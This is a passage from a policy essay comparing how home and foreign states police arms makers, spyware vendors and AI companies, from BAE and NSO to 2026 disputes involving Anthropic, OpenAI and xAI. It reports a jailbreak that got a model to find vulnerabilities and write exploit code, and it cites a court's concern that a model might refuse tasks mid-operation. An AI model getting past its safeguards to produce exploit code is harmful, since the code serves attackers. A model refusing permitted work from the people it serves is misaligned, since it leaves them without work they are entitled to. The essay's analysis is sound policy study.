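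American prosecutors chose charges that did not require them to prove a bribe. Between 2000 and 2002, BAE told US agencies that it would introduce checks against foreign bribery, but it knowingly failed to do so, according to the US Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million*. It also concealed commissions that it should have declared in connection with American arms export licences. Prosecutors could prove these offences by comparing what BAE had told American officials with what it had done. They did not have to establish whether the Saudi government had approved the payments, which was a particular difficulty for a British bribery case.

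BAE's admissions nevertheless covered much of what the SFO had been looking for. The company had set up a firm in the British Virgin Islands, partly to obstruct investigators, and paid more than £135 million and $14 million through it. BAE had provided "substantial benefits" to a Saudi official with influence over fighter purchases. It had also agreed to transfer more than £10 million and $9 million to an intermediary's Swiss account, knowing that part of the money would probably reach the same official.

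None of the admitted crimes involved BAE's American subsidiary. The United States had power over the British parent because the parent had made promises to American agencies and took part in exports that needed American licences. The US military was also BAE's largest customer, so the company could hardly refuse to cooperate. Few other countries could get as much leverage over a foreign company from access to their markets.

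Washington probably faced less pressure than London did. A British security official had written in 2006 that the Saudis saw the United States as their key foreign partner, so they would have had more to lose by carrying out a threat to end cooperation with it. Although Britain, the firm's home state, had stopped its own Saudi inquiry, it still helped the United States punish the firm, and the US Department of Justice thanked the SFO for "significant assistance".

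### Heckler & Koch and the false certificates

Germany punished one of its own arms manufacturers, Heckler & Koch, over rifle exports to Mexico. Between 2005 and 2007, the company exported 4,219 assault rifles there with the approval of German export authorities, according to Courthouse News. The German news outlet NRWZ reported that some of the rifles reached four troubled Mexican states that Germany had not approved, because the paperwork named other states as the recipients.

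In 2019 a court in Stuttgart gave a sales manager and a clerk suspended prison sentences of 22 and 17 months over Heckler & Koch's illegal arms sales to Mexico. It acquitted three former executives and confiscated €3.7 million, according to DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021). The company had to give up all its revenue from the sales, not just its profit. It appealed and lost.

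The prosecution was easier than the BAE case in several ways. The false statements, the accused and the money were all within reach of German courts, and nobody seems to have threatened Germany with the loss of an ally. The employees had also deceived German officials, so their crime harmed the licensing system itself.

Even so, the case exposed a gap in the law. In BGH (2021), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that end-use declarations are not part of a licence under the War Weapons Control Act, according to *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), a statement by the human rights group ECCHR. An exporter who obtains a licence with a false declaration and sends rifles to the wrong Mexican state may therefore still have a valid licence to send them to Mexico.

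German foreign trade law makes end-use declarations binding but carries lighter penalties, so the two employees received milder sentences, NRWZ reported. The court suggested that parliament might need to change the law. The problem could be just as serious for surveillance software, since a promise made only in the end-user certificate may be harder to enforce than a licence condition.

According to The Caravel's *Heckler & Koch Fined for Illegal Arms Sales in Mexico*, a whistleblower first exposed the diversion, which the German authorities' own checks had not detected.

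### American weapons in Yemen

Auditors can check whether officials were looking for crimes, even when there is no suspected crime to prosecute. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined American support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen. The two countries' air strikes and other attacks had reportedly caused extensive harm to civilians.

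GAO's *Yemen* (2022) puts the military support that the two countries received through the Pentagon between 2015 and 2021 at $54.6 billion or more. Support on this scale gave the United States unusual power over both governments. Yet the Pentagon had not reported investigating any possible unauthorised use of the equipment, and the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any.

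The Arms Export Control Act requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly when it receives information that a recipient has used American arms for unauthorised purposes. But neither department had internal procedures for investigating how recipients used the weapons, according to Just Security's *Assessing Civilian Casualties Linked to U.S.-Made Weapons in Yemen*. A duty to report information does little if nobody has the job of collecting it. It may even discourage officials from looking, since they only have to report what they know.

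According to WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022), officials told GAO that they considered civilian harm when deciding on new sales and had made some effort to understand how far the two countries used American equipment in Yemen. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, a group of senators then pressed the departments for answers and complained that the Pentagon did not track how the two countries used at least $319 million in logistics support and other services. The Pentagon replied that officials also took reports of civilian harm seriously after a transfer, and that in February 2021 President Joe Biden had ended American support for offensive operations in the war.

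That reply describes a general judgment about the client rather than an investigation. An official who weighs reports of civilian deaths before approving the next sale may never learn whether a particular air strike broke the terms of the last one. The Biden decision suggests that the United States could change its policy without such investigations, but that decision came roughly six years into the period GAO examined.

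GAO did not establish that American weapons caused any particular deaths, and its criticism concerns what officials knew rather than what the two countries did. Statistics on arms exports cannot show whether officials overlooked abuses or knew about them and approved the sales anyway. In this case, GAO found that officials had reports of abuse but no system for following them up.

### How WhatsApp sued an Israeli company in California

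The most detailed public account of how NSO's Pegasus spyware worked came from a lawsuit that WhatsApp filed in California in October 2019, even though Israel could have inspected NSO's offices at any time. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had used its messaging system to send spyware to about 1,400 devices.

In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), NSO argued that the US District Court for the Northern District of California had no authority over it. Under American law, the court had to decide whether NSO had committed an intentional act, aimed it at California, and knowingly caused harm there. The parties mostly disputed the second point. Evidence showed that Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp servers in California 43 times in May 2019. NSO replied that WhatsApp's system had chosen those servers, so NSO could not have aimed at them.

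Only the Pegasus code could have settled this, and NSO had not produced it in a usable form. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, had ordered NSO to hand over code showing everything the spyware did. NSO offered only the code from one server, and only Israeli citizens in Israel could inspect it. NSO suggested that WhatsApp hire Israeli lawyers or ask the Israeli government for an export licence.

Hamilton called this arrangement "simply impracticable" for a lawsuit in California. As a penalty, the court treated NSO's use of the Californian servers as deliberate, which helped establish the court's jurisdiction over the company. Hamilton could have ruled against NSO outright for its conduct but chose a milder sanction.

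This penalty helps explain why Hamilton got further than José Luis Calama, the Spanish judge whose requests Israel ignored. Calama had to identify a criminal suspect and could not do so without the missing evidence. In a civil case like Hamilton's, a judge can hold missing evidence against the company that withheld it. Hamilton therefore needed less help from Israel, although NSO still had to care enough about the outcome to defend itself in an American court.

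As NSO's suggestion of an export licence shows, the licensing rules that let Israel stop a sale to a dictator can also keep a vendor's code from a foreign court.

### What Israel reportedly did with the documents

Israel may have done more than rely on its export rules. *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) reports that in July 2020 the government obtained an order to seize documents from NSO's offices. At the time, NSO faced possible disclosure of files to WhatsApp, which Israel feared would seriously damage its national security and foreign relations. The government also obtained a gag order that stopped the Israeli press from reporting the seizure.

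Leaked files suggest that justice ministry officials also edited one of NSO's court filings, removing passages that implied Israel itself used the company's technology. Some of their apparent suggestions appeared word for word in the version NSO filed. Maggie Gardner, a law professor at Cornell, told Rueckert and Pfenniger that such editing is not necessarily improper, as long as the company does not present the filing as solely its own view.

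The evidence for these claims varies in quality. The emails came from hackers who may have links to Iran, and Amnesty International could not verify them cryptographically. It found no obvious signs of tampering in the other files it checked. Rueckert and Pfenniger also had an official Israeli document and background sources. The justice ministry denies obstructing the American case.

If the account is accurate, Israel used its physical access to a company it hosts to keep evidence from a foreign court. Two years later, the same access let Amit Merari's team examine NSO's system in the inquiry into the Israeli police. A home state can thus learn more than anyone else and also decide who else sees the evidence. Apple cited the reports of Israeli interference when it asked to drop its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 (Abreu, 2024, *Apple files to drop lawsuit against NSO following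 revelations by Forbidden Stories*). According to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, Apple also feared that the case would force it to reveal how it defends its products.

### The penalty and the injunction

Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp, finding that NSO had broken US federal and Californian computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in statutory damages and $167.25 million in punitive damages (Villegas Bravo, 2025, *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*).

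The punitive award was about 376 times the statutory damages. American courts usually limit that ratio, and Hamilton cut the award that October to $4 million, about nine times the statutory damages (9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million). CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported that Hamilton thought a higher ratio might be justified for "particularly egregious" conduct, but that courts had not yet heard enough smartphone surveillance cases to put NSO's conduct in that category. Courts have heard few such cases partly because vendors and their home states make them hard to bring.

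The $4 million in punitive damages was less than 1 percent of what NSO already owed its creditors. The injunction against targeting WhatsApp's users was potentially more serious, and NSO had told the court that such an order could force it out of business. But the injunction did not apply to NSO's customers or to Meta's other products.

How much the exemption for customers matters depends on who operates Pegasus. In a 2024 order, Hamilton described NSO's clients as using the software to send files to targets. Other documents from the case indicate that NSO itself operates the spyware, according to *NSO* (Kirchgaessner, 2024). If so, the injunction covers much of an attack through WhatsApp, but if customers carry out most of the attack, they can continue without violating the injunction.

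In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the injunction and asked the court to hold it in contempt. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reported that WhatsApp had disrupted attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links. Jungco's *Meta* (2026) reported that the attempts targeted fewer than ten people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon.

Judge Hamilton rejected WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt on 16 October. WhatsApp had relied on a statement by one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain its detection methods in detail, because spyware companies could use the details to evade detection. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk" and ruled that the remaining evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s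 bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

The ruling leaves open whether NSO broke the order. A lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That seems too strong, since a judge can sometimes let only lawyers and experts see sensitive evidence. But any state that tries to control a foreign vendor through its courts has no inspectors in the vendor's offices, so it depends for evidence on private companies that may prefer to keep their methods secret. NSO was also appealing against the injunction in mid-2026, according to Security Affairs' *Meta Accuses NSO of Violating WhatsApp Court Injunction*.

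### Foreign victims in American courts

WhatsApp could sue because it is an American company with servers in California. The people whose phones NSO's customers infect usually have no such connection. Pegasus operators infected the devices of staff at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. The journalists sued NSO in the same Californian court, but in March 2024 a judge dismissed the case as "entirely foreign".

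An appeals court overturned that decision, but the lower court dismissed the case again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal. American judges had also dismissed separate suits by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean and an Egyptian citizen. Hamilton observed that these suits appeared to differ from WhatsApp's mainly in the plaintiffs' citizenship or residence.

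The judges were reasonably concerned that if any victim of a foreign vendor could sue in California, California courts would be deciding disputes between foreigners about events abroad. But the El Faro journalists would otherwise have to sue in Israel, which licenses NSO's exports, or in El Salvador.

### Who gets punished, and for what

| Case | Response of the home state | Response of another state | Main evidence |
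|---|---|---|---|
| BAE in Saudi Arabia | Britain stopped its inquiry | $400 million fine in the United States | False statements to American agencies |
| Heckler & Koch in Mexico | Two convictions, €3.7 million confiscated | – | False end-use declarations |
| American arms in Yemen | No evidence of an investigation | – | GAO's review of the two departments |
| NSO and WhatsApp | Israel reportedly seized NSO's files | Damages and an injunction in the United States | Traffic through WhatsApp's servers |

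Courts punished the firms mainly for wrongs against institutions and companies in the courts' own countries. BAE had deceived American agencies, Heckler & Koch's employees had deceived German licensing officials, and NSO had broken into an American company's system. No penalty was for harm to people whom a client government attacked or spied on. Effective courts may therefore offer little protection against misuse by client governments, wherever the firm is based.

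Four cases are too few to establish whether home states or foreign states punish misconduct more reliably, and adding more court cases would not solve the problem, because court files cover only misuse that somebody has detected and taken to court. Suppose companies in one country make 200 abusive sales. Their home state has jurisdiction over all of them and prosecutes ten. A foreign state has jurisdiction over ten of the other sales, because the sellers lied to its officials, and it prosecutes five. The home state has prosecuted twice as many sales, but only 5 percent of those within its jurisdiction, compared with 50 percent for the foreign state. A researcher with only the 15 court files could not calculate either percentage.

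The missing cases could support either answer, because they include both sales that a home state quietly stopped and abuses that it never investigated. Audits reduce this problem because they can record that officials failed to investigate, but audits are also selective. GAO chose to examine Yemen after years of reports about civilian deaths there.

Chance also affects what becomes public. In the BAE case, the British government at first told the court only that it had received "further representations" about the public interest. The Saudi threat entered the court record because two campaign groups sued and the government's lawyers then secured the release of some documents.

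## American AI companies under home and foreign governments

In June 2026 the United States used export law to take offline two AI models made by an American company. Earlier that year it had tried to make the same company drop its limits on military use. In January foreign governments acted against another American AI product. In December two American developers found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and told the US government first. Because all four episodes occurred in the same industry and year, they allow a closer comparison of home and foreign control than cases from different decades.

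### The order of 12 June

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, as the same model with much stronger safeguards.

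At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. No export official in the spyware cases had this much power over a product already in use.

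The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. On that evidence, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere despite the order.

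But Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. Officials may have feared that a better jailbreak would unlock everything Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find such a jailbreak one day.

### The legal basis and the terms of release

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter relied on a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on another that applies when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

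The letter went beyond the Commerce Department's earlier practice, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

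The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, nevertheless saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. If the courts agree, the United States will have closed the gap that lets surveillance vendors serve foreign customers through the cloud without clearly needing a licence.

The department relaxed the order in stages, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

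Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that matter for national security, along with computing power for government testing and research. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks it in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced similar pressure. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration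 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Oversight or retaliation

The case for the order is that officials had evidence of a bypass in a model with exceptional hacking abilities. They could restore access later but could not undo a serious cyberattack. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported abilities give some factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services. Several critics of the order also support the underlying power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

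Anthropic mainly objects that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so if one such jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic at first had to work out for itself what to fix.

The order also came ten days after President Donald Trump signed an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. That executive order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold for government review. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

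Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, calls the result a de facto licensing system and warns that a president could abuse it in secret. Hypothetically, the government could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other party's. Without published rules, outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism.

The digital rights group EFF goes further and argues that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Some evidence supports this theory. The two sides were fighting in court at the time, and the Commerce Department left alone other models that could do what the Amazon researchers had shown. But the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are evidence against it. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the news about OpenAI to mean that the government was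 not singling out Anthropic. OpenAI also had a contract with the Pentagon, so a dispute over military use is unlikely to explain the limits on its model.

Officials did not treat the two companies equally, however. They sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch. They may have had a real security concern and also been quicker to act on it against a company they disliked.

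A government with arbitrary power can still stop misuse, but that power may make misuse harder to discover. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that reporting it could get the product recalled. Published criteria for recalls would reduce that worry.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

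In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

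Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

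Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its ban on mass surveillance therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise, much as an end-user certificate for spyware depends on a foreign ministry keeping its own. By contrast, Anthropic could cut off users of Fable 5 within hours.

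### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Congress passed the first law in 2010 because of concerns about global supply chains. It covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second is a supply chain security law from 2018.

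In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Government lawyers backed away from that claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

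Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and applied the 2010 law more broadly than its meaning allows. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the designation, writing, "I think we are very close here." But she accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier it chooses.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September and upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting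 of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026).

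Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, and the judges also considered different risks. Lin looked for signs of sabotage and found none. Katsas accepted a broader danger, that a model might refuse a task at the wrong moment. That danger is real, but Lin's ruling suggests it may be manageable. When an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the government's disease control agency in 2025, Anthropic worked with officials to fix this. The government also conceded in California that Claude's technology is no riskier than that of any other opaque AI model.

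On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the government.

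### Who should decide on military use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". The principle is a good one, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own moral conditions, a country's defence would depend on the views of a few executives, and the next company to make demands might have worse values than Anthropic. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon telephone the company at the moment it needed an exception, which a commander could hardly rely on in combat.

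However, the principle assumes that the government is not the one misusing the technology. "All lawful uses" lets the Pentagon judge, often in secret, what the law allows. American intelligence agencies have got this wrong before, as the illegal surveillance programme after the 2001 attacks showed. Some abuses may also be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered them, as Amodei argued about surveillance. None of this proves that the Pentagon planned either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them.

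Other vendors also limit what one company can achieve by refusing. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Because the state was the customer in this case, the availability of substitutes weakened the supplier's control rather than the state's.

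The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This would answer both sides' best arguments, because elected representatives would make the decision and the limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. Until Congress acts, the government's power over American AI companies does little to prevent misuse by the government itself. In this dispute, officials used that power to try to remove two safeguards.

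### Grok and the foreign regulators

The third episode began as misuse by private users. At the start of January 2026, users were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Grok posted the results on Musk's social network, X. Some of the images showed children.

The table combines dates from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) and The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*.

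| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India demands that X remove the images and report back within 72 hours |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demands an explanation |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 10 January | Indonesia becomes the first country to block Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia restricts access to Grok |
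| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's governor calls for an investigation, and xAI restricts image editing |
| Later in January | Malaysia restores access after X adds safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation, and French police raid X's Paris office |

The American federal government was slower. As of 16 January, no federal regulator had officially responded. A Justice Department official promised to prosecute people who make or possess AI-generated child abuse images, apparently without mentioning Grok. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their terms of service against the app. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the Take It Down Act of 2025, called the images a clear violation of it, so a lack of law was probably not the main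 obstacle. California acted sooner than the federal government, so American authorities did not act as a single home state, and neither did Swiss or British authorities in earlier cases.

xAI first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Its broader restrictions came on 14 January, four days after Indonesia's block and on the same day as California's announcement. Nobody outside the company can say which government made the difference, or whether bad publicity would have been enough. Malaysia provides the best evidence of foreign influence. It said that access would remain restricted until Grok had effective safeguards, and it lifted the restriction once X had added some. The Philippines likewise agreed to restore access after the developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools. Neither country needed an AI company of its own to do this.

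The protection varied by country, though. xAI stopped Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, but it blocked the generation of such images only "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name. This fits Bradford's theory, since xAI could easily treat countries differently. People in countries without a suitable law had only the general restriction on editing to protect them.

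In early February the British and EU investigations were still open. Ofcom had warned that X could face a ban or a multimillion-pound fine. The Commission was examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, as EU digital services rules require.

The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps through an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force in July. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is not limited to Grok, so it also makes switching to another product harder for users. The ban is only days old, so nobody yet knows how well national authorities will enforce it against providers with no offices or staff in Europe.

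### Early warning about cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

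Washington used its head start on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency received a briefing from the United States and confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

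Of the four episodes, this one best supports the idea that a state gains from having the industry at home. American officials could begin protecting their networks before the public knew there was a problem. Britain, a close intelligence ally, depended on Washington's decision to share the information, and states without such ties may have had to wait for the announcement. Anthropic had promised in June to tell the government quickly about jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. That habit of cooperation may have helped, although the promise did not mention discoveries in mathematics.

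The same head start would also help with spying. The NSA both protects American networks and reads foreign communications, and American intelligence exploited secret weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines for decades. The NSA's public call for a faster switch suggests that it put protection first this time. Outsiders cannot check whether it also used the head start to spy before other countries could respond.

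### How the four episodes compare

| Episode | Knowledge | Legal reach | Willingness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | Home state learned of Amazon's report | Export law, in an untested use | High | Two models offline for everyone, new safeguards |
| Pentagon dispute | Pentagon knew its own uses, Anthropic did not | Two supply chain laws, with split rulings | High, but to remove limits | Anthropic lost contracts and kept its limits |
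| Grok images | Open to everyone on X | National blocks and online safety law | High abroad and in California, slower in federal agencies | Restrictions that varied by country |
| Cryptography | Home state first, Britain through Washington | Not needed, because the companies volunteered | High for protecting networks | Earlier move to safer standards |

Willingness varied the most of the four factors in the earlier illustration. The US government acted within three days of a model's release when it feared that foreign intelligence services might exploit it. Two weeks after the first reports about Grok, no federal regulator had officially responded. When the Pentagon was the customer, it pushed for fewer limits. The same home state can therefore be a strict regulator, a slow one or a possible source of misuse, depending on whose interests are at risk.

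Foreign governments did well against Grok partly because the images were public, so regulators needed no inside information, and because xAI had users to lose in each country. A hacking model would be much harder for them to control. Indonesia could block Fable 5 on its own territory, but that would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the model to attack Indonesian banks. Only Anthropic or the American government could cut that criminal off. The June order also showed that Washington could cut off the banks' own defenders, and some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch".

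None of the means governments used to control the companies in these episodes depended on who owned them. The Commerce Department could have sent Anthropic the same letter even if a Canadian fund had owned all its shares. Foreign ownership might have changed how much the department trusted the company, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI chose to warn Washington first, but this is a guess, since there are only four episodes and none involved a change of owner.

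## National AI champions outside the United States

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that after the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. A state that backs its own AI developer gains some protection against such a shutdown. Supporters of national champions often treat this security of supply as proof that the state also gains control over misuse.

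The second benefit may be small. Suppose a national developer has a fifth of its home market, and 1,000 fraudsters in the country use AI to write scam messages. If fraudsters choose models the way everyone else does, 200 of them use the national one. The government gets the developer to block all 200, but half of them switch to a foreign model. The national champion has helped to stop 100 fraudsters, or 10 percent of the total. A rule covering every AI service sold in the country would be as effective if it stopped one fraudster in ten.

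### What a smaller state can own

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training the most capable models independently. Those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts of electricity, while a leading training cluster needs 130 to 180.

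Running, adapting and testing models costs much less. The table gives Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, and its last column is an inference about control.

| What the state owns | Rough cost | Supply problem it eases | Control over misuse it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that run open or licensed models for public bodies | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign state cuts off access | Records of how its own agencies use AI |
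| National data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal | Foreigners see sensitive data | Evidence about local businesses and agencies |
| Models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million each | The market neglects local needs | Safeguards in those versions only |
| Skilled staff who test models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Nobody can judge what a model does | Early warning about dangerous models |

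These assets mostly help a state monitor its own agencies and local businesses. This is useful because an inspector can read the records on a publicly owned machine, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. But the assets give the state no more control over a foreign criminal who uses someone else's model.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. Europe built its Galileo system partly because the United States could deny others access to GPS in a crisis. Galileo gave Europe its own signal but no control over how others used GPS.

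With AI, the two aims can also conflict. A government that has stored an open model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer's home state decides, provided it has enough machines (the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3 model). For the same reason, nobody can take the model away from a criminal group that has stored it.

Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London AI company, for more than $500 million supports the case for domestic ownership better than the spyware sales do. NSO's and Paragon's research stayed in Israel after their sales, but DeepMind's most capable models are now American products, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls the sale a major strategic loss. A British owner might have kept those models under British law, though it might also have lacked the money to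 build them.

### France and Mistral

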